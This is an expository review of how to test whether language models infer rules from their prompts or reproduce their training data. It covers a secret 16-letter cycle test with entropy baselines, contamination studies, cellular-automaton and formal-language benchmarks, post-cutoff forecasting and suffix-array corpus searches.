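Kolmogorov complexity makes the conflict more precise. The complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A short program can print a thousand numbers from the rule above, so their complexity is low. Most strings have no such program, because there are 2ᵏ strings of k bits but fewer than 2ᵏ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than k − 10 bits. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of k bits can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits.

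A predictable sequence is, roughly, one that is much longer than the shortest program for its generator. Short programs are scarce. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) designed a simple computer with five types of instruction and listed every valid program of up to 13 instructions. There were 86 million, so about 26 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Many programs also do the same thing. A smaller set, with programs of up to six instructions, produced only 683 different patterns of behaviour across the inputs they used.

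Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that uses this scarcity. It is the kind of mixture that Bloem's method approximates, but it includes every generator that a computer can run. Delétang and colleagues describe it as giving a generator whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. The fixed penalty for not knowing the generator is then at most ℓ bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that Solomonoff's predictor predicts well only when the sequence is sufficiently longer than the generator's program.

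No computer can calculate this mixture exactly. Even an ideal predictor can predict well without discovering the rule. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) applies Solomonoff's theorem to children learning grammar and points out that an ideal learner's predictions will come to match the language, though the learner may not recover the grammar that produced it.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) notes that simple data have a higher probability under Solomonoff's weights. A real corpus isn't a sample from that distribution, but short rules are the ones people think of, teach and program, so they are also the most likely to have left some output in a corpus. If a tester chooses a simpler rule to give a model a fair chance of inferring it, someone is more likely to have used that rule already.

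"Short" also depends on the programming language. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard result that changing the language changes K(x) by no more than a constant, but for short sequences the constant can affect K(x) more than the sequence does. Ozelim and Zenil had this problem with their own machine. Its memory starts full of zeros, so printing a zero takes a shorter program, and when they weighted programs by length, the first symbol was a 1 only 28 per cent of the time. They corrected the bias by also counting a version of the machine with zeros and ones exchanged.

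What is simple for a language model presumably depends on its training corpus, since no one programming language defines simplicity for it. Alphabetical order would take a fairly long program on a machine with five instructions, but it is very common in the web text used to train models. Ozelim and Zenil told the models only that one fixed program had produced the examples, without describing the machine. Some models answered up to 92 per cent of the questions correctly, but their probabilities were nearly always far from those of the ideal predictor for that machine. The researchers accept that this gap isn't evidence of irrationality, because it may come from different assumptions about what a typical program does.

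A trained model also only approximates its ideal, and the approximation can be worst on the sequences a tester most wants to try. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how this could happen. Suppose one training sequence in a billion begins with a certain opening, and the model guesses at random on the million binary symbols that follow. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its average loss on a training sequence, so training does very little to correct the error. If a tester then uses a generator whose sequences always begin with that opening, the model will guess at random on the next million symbols.

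This result concerns the worst case. The extra error stays small when averaged over generators in proportion to their weight in training. But the result does mean that low loss on ordinary text can't replace a test on rare generators, even for a model that is close to the ideal predictor on average.

### How similar is too similar?

Researchers disagree about how far contamination extends beyond exact copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) counts a test as contaminated if the model has been exposed to "semantically neighboring information" that is enough to point towards the answer. *DCR* (2025) uses four levels of contamination, the broadest of which covers any training text whose similarity in meaning to the test exceeds a threshold. Its example pairs a test sentence about Donald Trump being the 47th president with a training sentence about Kamala Harris losing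 the 2024 election. Someone has to choose the threshold, and it is hard to see how to apply it to a sequence like "12 40 42 39", which has no meaning to compare.

Under the broadest definition, a sequence is present in the training data if it shares any regularity with that data, even the use of multiplication, so a model's success on a sequence could never be evidence against the corpus-imitation account. If only the exact string counts as present, almost every test uses an absent sequence, including a test on tomorrow's temperatures from a weather station with a century of records online.

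Spiesberger and colleagues provide some evidence that checking only for exact copies is too narrow a standard. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They searched 1 per cent of the pretraining text and all of the later training data for Olmo 3, a language model with open training data. They found duplicates for all the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of those from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicate pairs.

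They then measured what such duplicates do to a score. MuSR is a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The researchers trained Olmo 3 further on material related to half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half:

| Further training | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Exact copies of the first half | 87% |
| Reworked versions of the first half | 86–88% |
| Most similar training texts that were not duplicates | 65–69% |

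The model's accuracy on the second half of the puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points, although it had not trained on exact or reworked copies of them. It did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but its accuracy on those was close to chance from the start. Since the MuSR puzzles share a method of construction, this is roughly what a tester should expect when the training data lacks the exact string but includes other puzzles made the same way. Part of the gain may have come from the worked answers, which a stronger model had written. In a more realistic experiment, with four duplicates of each first-half puzzle among 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the second half was still 10 to 11 points higher than without them.

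The last row of the table is evidence against the broad view. It mattered whether a text shared the puzzles' solution, but texts that only resembled the puzzles made almost no difference, so similarity alone is a poor measure of contamination.

Even under this standard, training doesn't stop helping at one fixed distance. Training on reworked versions of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, produced little or no gain, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Training on reworked versions of the MBPP exercises helped even with HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, where accuracy rose from 55 to 67 per cent. The relevant family for those exercises was therefore evidently wider than one test set.

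### Stating the degree before the test

Familiar and unfamiliar generators have no natural boundary between them, so testers and critics need to choose one before they know the result. If a model succeeds on a generator that both sides had called unfamiliar, and the critic then decides it was familiar, the success provides little evidence for either account.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro makes a similar complaint about debates over machine intelligence. He accepts that researchers should check for overlap with training data, but objects to critics who use contamination to dismiss every result without saying what would satisfy them. He asks critics to set a testable criterion in advance, one they would also apply to people.

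Defining "absent" in advance is the most useful of these suggestions here. The comparison with people is less useful. Gilestro points out that mathematicians also learn from problems like the ones they later solve, which is a good reason not to treat exposure as disqualifying. But the comparison doesn't help to decide whether a particular model inferred a rule from its prompt or had already learned it.

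For the sequence with eight multipliers, a tester could state that the exact string and its near-copies are absent by the counting bound, that these multipliers are almost certainly absent, and that the format and the family of rules are present. Success would then rule out memorisation of the string, but it would not be evidence against the model having learned from its corpus how to solve rules of this family.

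Claims that a whole format or family is absent need other support, such as a search of the corpus or control over what goes into it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives a small example of control. The researchers considered it hard to define what is truly unfamiliar to a model trained on a huge corpus, so they proposed training one from scratch on simple stories by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes. They then put one typo into a chosen percentage of the words in the test text. Typos as a whole family are new to that model, and the percentage sets how far the test text departs from the training text.

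Critics who think that models only imitate their corpus should also say which degree of absence would make a model fail. If they expect failure on a new generator in a familiar family, the eight-multiplier sequence already tests their view fairly. If they expect it only on a new family, the tester needs a different kind of rule, and both sides have to agree beforehand that the corpus contains nothing like it.

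## How can a sequence be built that is predictable but absent from the training data?

The sequence with eight multipliers was new but predictable because the tester drew its rule at random. The same method works with other large families of rules. In order, the tester should:

1. Choose the degree of absence that the test requires, and write it down.
2. Draw a rule at random from a large family, using a secret key.
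3. Write its output in arbitrary symbols, each of which is a single token for the model.
4. Calculate the entropy rate.
5. Calculate or measure how simpler predictors do on the same strings.
6. Shuffle a copy of each string to use as a control.
7. Record the model's log loss at every position, over many keys.

### A secret cycle of sixteen letters

Suppose a tester wants the exact string and its near-copies to be absent, and preferably the particular rule too, but accepts that the family of rules may be familiar. The symbols are the letters A to P. The key is a cycle that visits all 16 letters before it returns to the start, for example

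```
A K D P G B M F O C J E N H L I (then A again)
```

To choose each new letter, the generator looks three places back. With probability 0.9 it prints the letter that comes next in the cycle, and otherwise it draws one of the 16 letters at random. If the first three letters are C, A and L, the output might be

```
C A L J K I E D M N P F H G O L B C
```

The fourth letter is J because J follows C in the cycle, and the fifth is K because K follows A. The ninth letter is noise. The sixth letter is I, so the rule gives A for the ninth, but the random draw gave M. The rule then continues from M, so the twelfth letter is F.

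There are 15! such cycles, or about 1.3 trillion, so choosing one takes about 40 random bits. The noise adds far more randomness. Even the most likely string of 1,000 letters has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁹⁴, so the counting bound makes it practically certain that the exact string is absent. The bound can't show that the cycle is absent, because a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has more starting positions than there are cycles. With 24 symbols, choosing a cycle takes more than 74 random bits, and the chance that the corpus contains a stretch long enough to identify the chosen one is at most about 2 in a billion.

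These figures apply only if the key is truly random. Many programs seed their random-number generator with a 32-bit number, so they can produce only 4.3 billion different keys, however many cycles exist.

The key also adds less novelty than its size suggests, because renaming the letters turns any of these cycles into any other, including the ordinary alphabet. It creates new pairings of letters but not a new kind of rule. A rule that depends on two earlier letters would be less familiar, but its table would have 256 entries of 4 bits each. A predictor would need about 1,000 bits to learn that table, so the strings would have to be much longer.

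Looking three places back may also be familiar, for example from tables with three columns. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) trains small transformers on interleaved Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one a fixed number of places back and the model has to work out that distance from the prompt. Success on the letter test would therefore not show that a model can learn a rule from an unfamiliar family.

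### The entropy rate and the baselines

The random draw sometimes lands on the letter that the rule would have given anyway, so that letter has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/16 = 0.90625. Each of the other 15 letters has a probability of 0.1/16 = 0.00625. The entropy rate is

−0.90625 log₂ 0.90625 − 15 × 0.00625 log₂ 0.00625 = 0.129 + 0.686 = 0.815 bits per letter.

Uniform guessing loses 4 bits per letter. Over 1,000 letters, the expected totals are:

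| Predictor | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 4,000 bits |
| Counts of adjacent pairs | Slightly over 4,000 bits |
| Counts of pairs three places apart | About 1,020 bits |
| Ideal learner that knows the family but not the key | About 865 bits |
| Predictor that has the key | About 825 bits |

The last figure is 12 bits for the first three letters, which nobody can predict, plus 813 bits for the other 997. The ideal learner is a mixture of all the possible cycles, and it needs about 40 bits more than a learner that starts with the key. If it also had to learn which distance from one to eight the rule used, it would need at most 3 more bits.

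Counting adjacent pairs hardly helps because neighbouring letters belong to separate chains, each following the cycle on its own. Counting longer strings would work in principle. *Selective Induction Heads* notes that a chain with a lag of k is also an ordinary chain that depends on the last k symbols, so counting strings of k + 1 symbols is enough. But there are 4,096 possible three-letter contexts, and most of them never appear in a string of 1,000 letters. A model that only counts what followed the last few letters would therefore fail this test.

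The 1,020-bit predictor counts which letters appear three places after each letter, and adds a sixteenth to every count so that no probability is zero. It has to learn each letter's successor separately, while the ideal learner can also use the fact that no two letters have the same successor.

A standard compressor is a useful check because it has not been trained on text. Gzip looks for repeated strings, which are rare here, so it should need about 4 bits per letter plus some overhead. Among the compressors that Delétang and colleagues describe, prediction by partial matching uses only contexts without gaps and would have the same difficulty. PAQ8 combines many predictors and also matches contexts with gaps, so it has a better chance of finding the rule. If PAQ8 did as well as a language model, the model's training data would not be needed to explain its success.

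We also learn very little about a language model from a sequence with too much noise. If the rule held only 30 per cent of the time, the entropy rate would be about 3.5 bits, and even a perfect predictor would barely beat guessing. Dai and colleagues had this problem with one of their hidden Markov models, whose transitions between 16 states had 3.5 bits of entropy out of a possible 4. The method that was given the true probabilities was hardly better than chance, and the language model had still not matched it after 2,048 symbols.

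### What each score would mean

The average loss over a whole string reflects both a model's earlier training and what it learns from the string, so the tester should plot the loss against position to separate them. The ideal learner starts at 4 bits, does most of its learning in the first hundred letters and then stays near 0.815 bits. A language model would probably start above 4 bits, because it must also learn that the string contains only these 16 letters. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy at ten lengths, doubling from 4 to 2,048 symbols, which is an easy way to see the shape of such a curve.

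The shuffled control contains the same letters as the real string in random order. A model's loss on it should stay near 4 bits once the model has learned the alphabet. If the loss falls clearly below that, uneven letter frequencies or a scoring error may explain part of the model's success on the real string.

One string isn't enough, because the amount of noise varies by chance. In a typical case, this variation alone moves the average over 1,000 letters by about 0.07 bits. Using a hundred keys reduces this to less than 0.01 bits. It also helps to use the same strings to score the predictor that has the key, because chance variation in the noise then affects both scores.

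| Average loss near the end | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 4 bits or more | The model has not found the rule |
| 1.5 to 4 bits | It has learned some of the pairs, or is unsure which earlier letter matters |
| About 1.4 bits | It copies from the most recent match |
| 0.8 to 1.0 bits | It combines evidence from many earlier matches |
| Clearly below 0.8 over many keys | The scoring has an error, or the model had access to the strings |

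The 1.4-bit row describes a model that finds the last place where the current letter, the one three places back, appeared and copies what came three places after it. This gives the right answer when both the earlier letter and the new one follow the rule, or when noise happens to produce the same letter twice:

0.90625² + 15 × 0.00625² = 0.822.

So the model is right 82 per cent of the time, and if its probabilities match that accuracy, its loss is 1.37 bits. A predictor that pools all the earlier matches can approach the maximum accuracy of 91 per cent.

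If the loss stays at 4 bits, the tester should find out whether the model failed to infer the rule or couldn't apply it. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) has a good way to do this. Its sequences use the letters A, B and C, and the next letter depends on the last one, two, four or eight. In one version the model is given only the sequence, and in the other it is also given the rule and its probabilities. If a model fails even when given the rule, it has trouble applying it, and the failure isn't evidence about whether the model can infer the rule.

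*Learning Source Structure* (2026) reviews proofs that a transformer of constant depth can represent the counts needed for a Markov chain of any fixed order, so failure wouldn't mean that the architecture makes the task impossible. The test is meant to show whether training on human text produces a model that represents these counts for letters three places apart.

### Measurements made after the training cutoff

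A tester can use measurements that nobody had made when training ended, instead of inventing a rule. Next month's river levels, for example, can't be in a corpus collected this month, and no secret key is needed to keep them out. But new river levels resemble those already recorded, so a model could predict them because it is familiar with river levels.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, measured how much the cutoff matters. They used 120 weekly series of Google search activity and split the test period at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They also tested two models built only for forecasting, whose published training data exclude both periods. The scores are average errors relative to a simple forecast, so lower is better:

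| Model | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 | +16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (forecasting only) | 0.563 | 0.573 | +2% |
| Moirai-2.0 (forecasting only) | 0.691 | 0.696 | +1% |

The forecasting models serve as a control, because their errors would also have risen sharply if the later period had been much harder to predict. The language models' advantage in the earlier period therefore probably came largely from their training data. That advantage was large enough that Gemini beat TimesFM before the cutoff but lost to it afterwards. Both language models are now old, but the comparison would work just as well for newer ones.

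A new series can also be predictable from other data in the corpus. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bus passenger numbers that then forecasts metro passenger numbers for the same months. The metro figures may be absent from the training data, but the bus figures show when people travelled. Weather records can likewise help a model predict solar power output for the same period. A measurement avoids this problem only if it comes from a period after everything in the training data, including any data the developer added after pretraining.

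Some testers therefore require models to submit forecasts before the events happen. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) describes a system that builds tasks from live public data and leaves out any task issued before a model joined. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) describes a similar system called Impermanent, in which models forecast activity on GitHub before it happens. In the paper's own main test, on the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones, the models made their forecasts after the event, but only for hours later than their public release. This keeps the answers out of the training data, but it is weaker than a live test because the person running the test could already have seen the answers.

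The main drawback is delay. *fev-bench* (2025) notes that a tester may have to wait months for the true values. Another drawback for non-human tests is that nobody knows the entropy rate of a river's readings. If a model's loss stops falling at 2 bits per reading, the tester can't tell whether the rest is noise or a pattern the model missed, as they could with the secret cycle.

### Random cellular automata

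Cellular automata are a good source of new rules because their tables grow very quickly. If each cell has k colours and its next colour depends on itself and r neighbours on each side, the table has k²ʳ⁺¹ entries, and a random table contains

k²ʳ⁺¹ log₂ k

random bits. For the elementary rules in the chess experiment this is only 8 bits, and people have described those rules many times. Four colours already give 64 entries and 128 bits.

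*CellARC* (Lžičař, 2025) is a test built from such rules, with two to six colours. Each task shows five rows of cells with their later states, then a new row whose later state the solver has to predict. A task contains at most 256 numbers in total. One set of 1,000 tasks resembles the released training tasks, and another contains the most chaotic rules and the least informative examples. The table shows the percentage of cells that each method predicted correctly.

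| Method | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the new row unchanged | 32.7 | 18.0 |
| Repeat the most common colour | 50.4 | 28.2 |
| Look up each neighbourhood in the examples | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| Transformer with 10 million weights, trained on 95,000 tasks | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort (100 tasks of each kind) | 62.3 | 48.1 |

GPT-5 scored 62.3 per cent on the 100 ordinary tasks, only 11.9 points above the 50.4 per cent that comes from repeating one colour. The small transformer did practically as well on the same tasks, with 61.2 per cent. On the 100 hard tasks, GPT-5 led it by 20 points. The examples in those tasks typically include only about half of the neighbourhoods in the new row, so the rest can't be looked up. GPT-5 probably did better by guessing the general form of the rule.

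In 87 per cent of the hard tasks, the rule depends only on the sum of the cells' colour numbers. That form may have been familiar, because most people learn about cellular automata by adding up neighbours. It also makes the rule simpler. Three cells with four colours have just ten possible sums, so the rule contains 20 random bits instead of 128. None of the baselines is an ideal learner, so it is unclear how close 48.1 per cent is to the best possible score. Testers who use automata should count the bits in the rules they actually draw, and work out how much of each answer the examples determine.

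Two studies of small models trained on automata show how that choice changes a test. In *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), the test rules are absent from training, but every possible neighbourhood appears in the prompt, so a model can answer correctly by finding the matching one and copying what followed it. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) uses a family of 262,144 (2¹⁸) rules and keeps half out of training. In its hardest version, the matching neighbourhood may be missing from the prompt, and the model then has to find the one that differs only in the central cell and reverse what happened there. Copying fails on these questions, so success is better evidence that the model has learned something about how the rules work.

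Automata are also becoming more familiar to language models, because some researchers now use their output as training data, as described in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). A random rule table will still be new to a model, but automata as a family may not be. Ozelim and Zenil's random programs could become familiar in the same way.

### Invented formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, and a finite automaton is a simple machine that checks whether a string belongs to the set. The machine reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, drew machines with three states at random. In one of their tasks the machine's verdict follows each symbol, as in

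```
a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a
```

Here 1 means that the string so far has an even number of a's. The full string has four a's, so the missing verdict is 1. A real test string had 30 symbols with 29 verdicts, and the basic prompt did not describe the rule.

Gupta and colleagues report that every model they tested, from small open ones to GPT-5, did worse than n-gram methods, which look for earlier places where the last few symbols were the same and predict whatever came next. This held whether the models answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The result is striking because an n-gram method needs no knowledge and a transformer can represent such a method.

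This result seems to conflict with the work of Dai and colleagues, whose language models beat n-gram counts on hidden Markov models. String length may explain much of the difference. Dai and colleagues used far longer strings, and 30 symbols may be too few for a language model to find the right method. The tasks also differ, since a single early verdict can determine a finite automaton's later ones exactly. Running the same automata with much longer strings would help separate these explanations. The possible effect of length is another reason to measure loss at many positions.

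Gupta and colleagues include a near-ideal learner as a baseline. It tries every three-state machine, discards those that disagree with the verdicts so far and takes a vote among the rest. This is feasible because three-state machines define only 78,786 different languages. But with so few languages, each specifiable in about 16 bits, they can't guarantee absence from the training data, as they acknowledge. Machines with more states would give that guarantee but make the exhaustive baseline impractical.

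Richer languages allow nested structures such as matching brackets. *RELIC* (2025) describes a program that generates new grammars of this kind to avoid contamination. For each grammar, the program produces up to ten valid and ten invalid strings of every length up to 50, and uses a parser to check that the invalid strings are invalid. Asking a model whether a string is valid makes scoring easy, but random guessing gets half of the answers right, so each answer carries little information. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses grammars that assign a probability to each choice. A tester can then calculate how probable each string is and compare a model's log loss with that figure, as with the secret cycle.

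### Symbols that merge

The letter test assumes that the model reads one letter at a time. If the tester leaves out the spaces, a tokenizer might divide CALJKIEDMNPF into CAL, JK, IED, MN and PF. The letter three places back is then sometimes one token earlier and sometimes two, and the model has to know how each token is spelled to use the rule. Delétang and colleagues had to accept a similar mismatch between characters and tokens with their photographs, because the number of tokens in each 2,048-character string varied with the picture.

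With a space before each letter, most tokenizers should produce one token per letter, but the tester should check for each model that 1,000 letters become exactly 1,000 tokens. A random cycle will also contain, on average, one alphabetical step, such as F to G, which a model may predict without having learned it from the string. Repeating the test with many keys, and with punctuation marks or unrelated words in place of letters, shows whether such associations affect the results.

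The tester may also be unable to see all the probabilities. Delétang and colleagues could see only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which was nearly enough to recover the full distribution. Some interfaces return fewer. Each noise letter has a probability of only 0.00625, so it may not appear in a short list, and the tester then can't calculate the loss at the points where it is largest.

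### Copying mistaken for rule learning

Copying looks like understanding when a sequence is smooth or repetitive. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) showed this with 135 chaotic systems, which have simple equations but never exactly repeat their behaviour. It compared several neural networks trained to forecast many kinds of series with a method that finds the earlier stretch of the prompt most similar to the latest values and copies what came after it.

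With 512 values in the prompt, the copying method had lower errors than all the networks. Chronos, one of the best networks, is built like a language model and often used the same strategy. Someone who saw only its accurate forecasts might have concluded that it had inferred the equations.

Zhang and Gilpin connect this to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Induction heads develop during training on ordinary text and work on any symbols, so they could explain many successes on non-human tests. *ICLR* (2025) uses a baseline to estimate how well such copying would do on a task in which the model traces paths through an invented network of words. The baseline gets full marks when the current word has already appeared in the prompt, and none otherwise. In the letter test, the chance that a given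 letter has appeared in the first l places is about 1 − (15/16)ˡ, or 96 per cent after 50 letters. Good performance after that point could come from copying, as long as the model copies at the right distance.

Copying and learning are also less distinct than they sound. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which induction heads combine many partial matches into a smoothed estimate of what comes next. A model that did this at a distance of three would behave like the predictor whose total loss is 1,020 bits. By the end of the string, it would lose about 0.95 bits per letter, close to the ideal learner's 0.82. The two differ more in how quickly they learn, because the ideal learner can rule out successors that other letters have already taken. Only a total loss well below 1,020 bits would suggest that a model had used the fact that the rule is a cycle.

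### Chat models with distorted probabilities

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this training changes the model's next-token probabilities and makes preferred answers much more likely. This can make a measurement of log loss unreliable even if the model has learned the rule.

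Suppose a chat model has worked out the whole cycle but gives the rule's letter a probability of 0.999 each time and splits the rest evenly among the other 15 letters. Its loss is almost zero when the rule holds, but 13.9 bits whenever noise produces a different letter. Its average loss is 1.30 bits, close to the 1.37 of a model that only copies the most recent match. Accuracy separates the two, at 91 per cent for the overconfident model and 82 per cent for the copier.

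*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports a related problem, that models get worse at producing random numbers after chat training. Testers should therefore use the base version if the developer has released one. Otherwise, they can report accuracy as well as log loss, or use separate strings to measure the model's overconfidence and correct for it.

### Tests that later models train on

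A sequence that was absent from training data when the tester made it can be in that data a year later. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traced the data behind 22 forecasting models and found several cases in which one model was trained on data used to test another. *fev-bench* asks people who submit results to declare any overlap between training and test data, but this works only if they know about the overlap and report it. Keeping the test data private avoids relying on these reports, but then other researchers can't see where their models fail.

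A better option with random generators is to make new strings, which takes almost no effort. Lžičař published his test tasks together with the program that makes them, so anyone who suspects memorisation can generate new tasks of the same difficulty. The same seed always gives the same tasks, which makes it easier to check someone else's results but means that the seed has to stay secret until testing is over.

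A tester can use a new key every time and publish the old ones for others to check, but new keys don't keep the whole family of strings unfamiliar. Once the program is public, a developer can train a model on millions of its strings, and the model may learn how to find any cycle from any key. The tester can no longer claim that the whole family is absent once the generator, or even a good description of it, gets into a training corpus.

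## How can one check that a test sequence was absent?

A tester who draws a fresh random key doesn't need to search for the resulting string, because the counting bound already limits the chance that it was in the training data. A search is necessary for the many tests that use public data or already published strings, and for claims about a whole format or family of rules. What a tester can check in these cases depends mainly on whether the developer has released the training text.

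### How an index finds any string

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows it. For the toy text "aabaca", the order is:

```
a        (position 6)
aabaca   (position 1)
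abaca    (position 2)
aca      (position 4)
baca     (position 3)
ca       (position 5)
```

Sorting puts all occurrences of a string next to each other. The first four lines begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times, while only one begins with "ac". To count a string, the program finds the first and last lines that begin with it, halving the search range at each step. Even for 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes only about 40 steps.

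Liu, Min and colleagues built such indexes for four open corpora, including the Pile and C4, with 5 trillion tokens in total. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting how often a string occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and a string of 1,000 tokens takes only slightly longer than a short one. The index for that corpus takes up 10 TB of disk space and can be built in about two days.

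*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44 per cent of the size of the text, which let it cover 46 TB. Searches are slower, at up to 25 seconds for 1,000 characters. But its index works on bytes, whereas the earlier one works on tokens, and this helps with non-human sequences. For example, if a tokenizer has joined the "8" at the start of a string to a "7" before it, a token search for the string will miss it, but a byte search will find it.

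*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies the token index to the outputs of earlier models in the OLMo family. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. The index includes data from later stages of training as well as the pretraining corpus. In one example, OLMo correctly calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found the same working in the data from the last stage, which a search of the pretraining corpus alone could have missed.

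The tool is less suitable for tables because a match can't continue past a full stop or a line break. It would split a list with one reading per line into separate rows, and would probably split it further at decimal points. Querying the index directly is better for numerical data.

### Checking one series of numbers

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an open corpus contains the first 100 numbers of the earlier series that begins 12 40 42 39 30 73. Its rule uses multipliers of five and three and remainders after division by 97.

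The tester first runs an exact search for the whole string, then repeats it with commas, tabs and line breaks in place of the spaces. These searches should preserve capitalization and punctuation. Researchers often ignore both when searching prose, but doing so here would delete decimal points and make different base64 strings identical.

A count of zero for the whole string is weak evidence, because one misprint in a copy is enough to hide it. The next step is therefore to search for shorter pieces. Xu and colleagues take every piece of 50 characters that starts at the beginning of a word, and calculate

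η = (number of pieces found in the corpus) / (number of pieces).

An item counts as clean if η is below 20 per cent and dirty if it is 80 per cent or more. Fifty characters cover 17 two-digit numbers, so a copy with every seventeenth number changed would count as perfectly clean. A hexadecimal string with no spaces has only one starting point under this rule, so the tester should start a piece at every character instead.

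Pieces that are too short match by accident. Xu and colleagues found the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated dialogue. For numbers, we can estimate the risk. If the corpus has M positions inside lists of two-digit numbers, and the numbers are spread evenly, the expected number of accidental matches for m pieces of k numbers is

m × M / 97ᵏ.

If M were 10 billion (an invented figure), a string of 100 numbers would have, on average, about 110 accidental matches for pieces of five numbers, one for pieces of six, and 0.01 for pieces of seven, so a match of seven numbers would be worth checking. Some numbers are more common than others in real lists, so the tester should run the same search on a few shuffled copies of the string to see how many matches arise by chance.

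The third step is to search for the format, using a pattern that matches any string of the right shape. This one finds ten two-digit numbers with spaces between them:

```
(\d\d ){9}\d\d
```

A suffix array can't answer such a query quickly, because the matches could begin with any digits and so be scattered across the index. The program has to scan the text instead. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this in *What's In My Big Data?* to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network). Scanning C4 took about 25 minutes on a large machine and cost roughly $4. At the same speed, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 40 hours, which is slow but affordable.

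The last step is to read a sample of the matches. Elazar and colleagues read 100 matches for each kind of pattern in each corpus. In the Pile, only 48 per cent of the apparent IP addresses were real. Elsewhere, the false matches included software version numbers in a Minecraft log and a paragraph number in a legal code. In The Stack, a corpus of program code, only 9 per cent of the apparent phone numbers were real.

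A sample of 100 gives a fairly rough estimate. If 48 are genuine, the true share is probably between 38 and 58 per cent. The sample also contains only strings that the pattern found, so the tester can't use it to estimate how many the pattern missed. To do that, the tester could collect lists of numbers from the corpus by another method and count how many the pattern matches.

Document lengths can reveal machine-made text even when the tester doesn't know which format to look for. The number of documents should vary smoothly with length, so a spike at one exact length suggests a template. Elazar and colleagues found that nearly 1 per cent of the Pile's documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, and traced them to DeepMind's generated mathematics exercises. Other spikes came from settings files that a game engine writes automatically and, in C4, from phone directory pages that differed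 only in the phone number.

### Two halves of one test set

Searching a corpus for a test can give different results for different parts of the test. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of the items in several test sets, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In one set, QNLI, each item pairs a question with a sentence that may contain the answer. They found 53.6 per cent of the sentences but only 1.8 per cent of the questions. The sentences come from Wikipedia, which many sites copy, while people wrote the questions specially.

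Many non-human tests use public data, as QNLI does. For example, a test that asks a model to continue last year's river levels uses public data even if the tester's instructions and scoring are new. The tester should search for the river levels separately from the instructions.

Length also affects these rates. Dodge and colleagues looked for short and long summaries from the same collection of Reddit posts, and found 24.9 per cent of the short ones and 1.9 per cent of the long ones. A long text has more places where a copy can differ, so part of this gap may come from the method rather than the corpus.

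Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets and did not find 67 of them. But one corpus, RedPajama, contained more than half of the items from eight of the remaining 15 sets, and it contained one set in full. A particular test set therefore still needs to be searched for, even when the average across test sets is low.

### What overlap counts miss

Exact matching can fail even on two copies of the same document. Elazar and colleagues compared S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, with peS2o, a cleaned version of it, and found no document identical in both because the cleaning had changed the formatting.

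The best evidence of how much this matters comes from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted these 50-token passages wherever they occurred in the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

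The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages word for word. The researchers searched the original corpus for similar text and found near-copies of every passage they checked. A copy with one changed token in the middle isn't an exact match, so it stayed in the training data and the models could learn from it.

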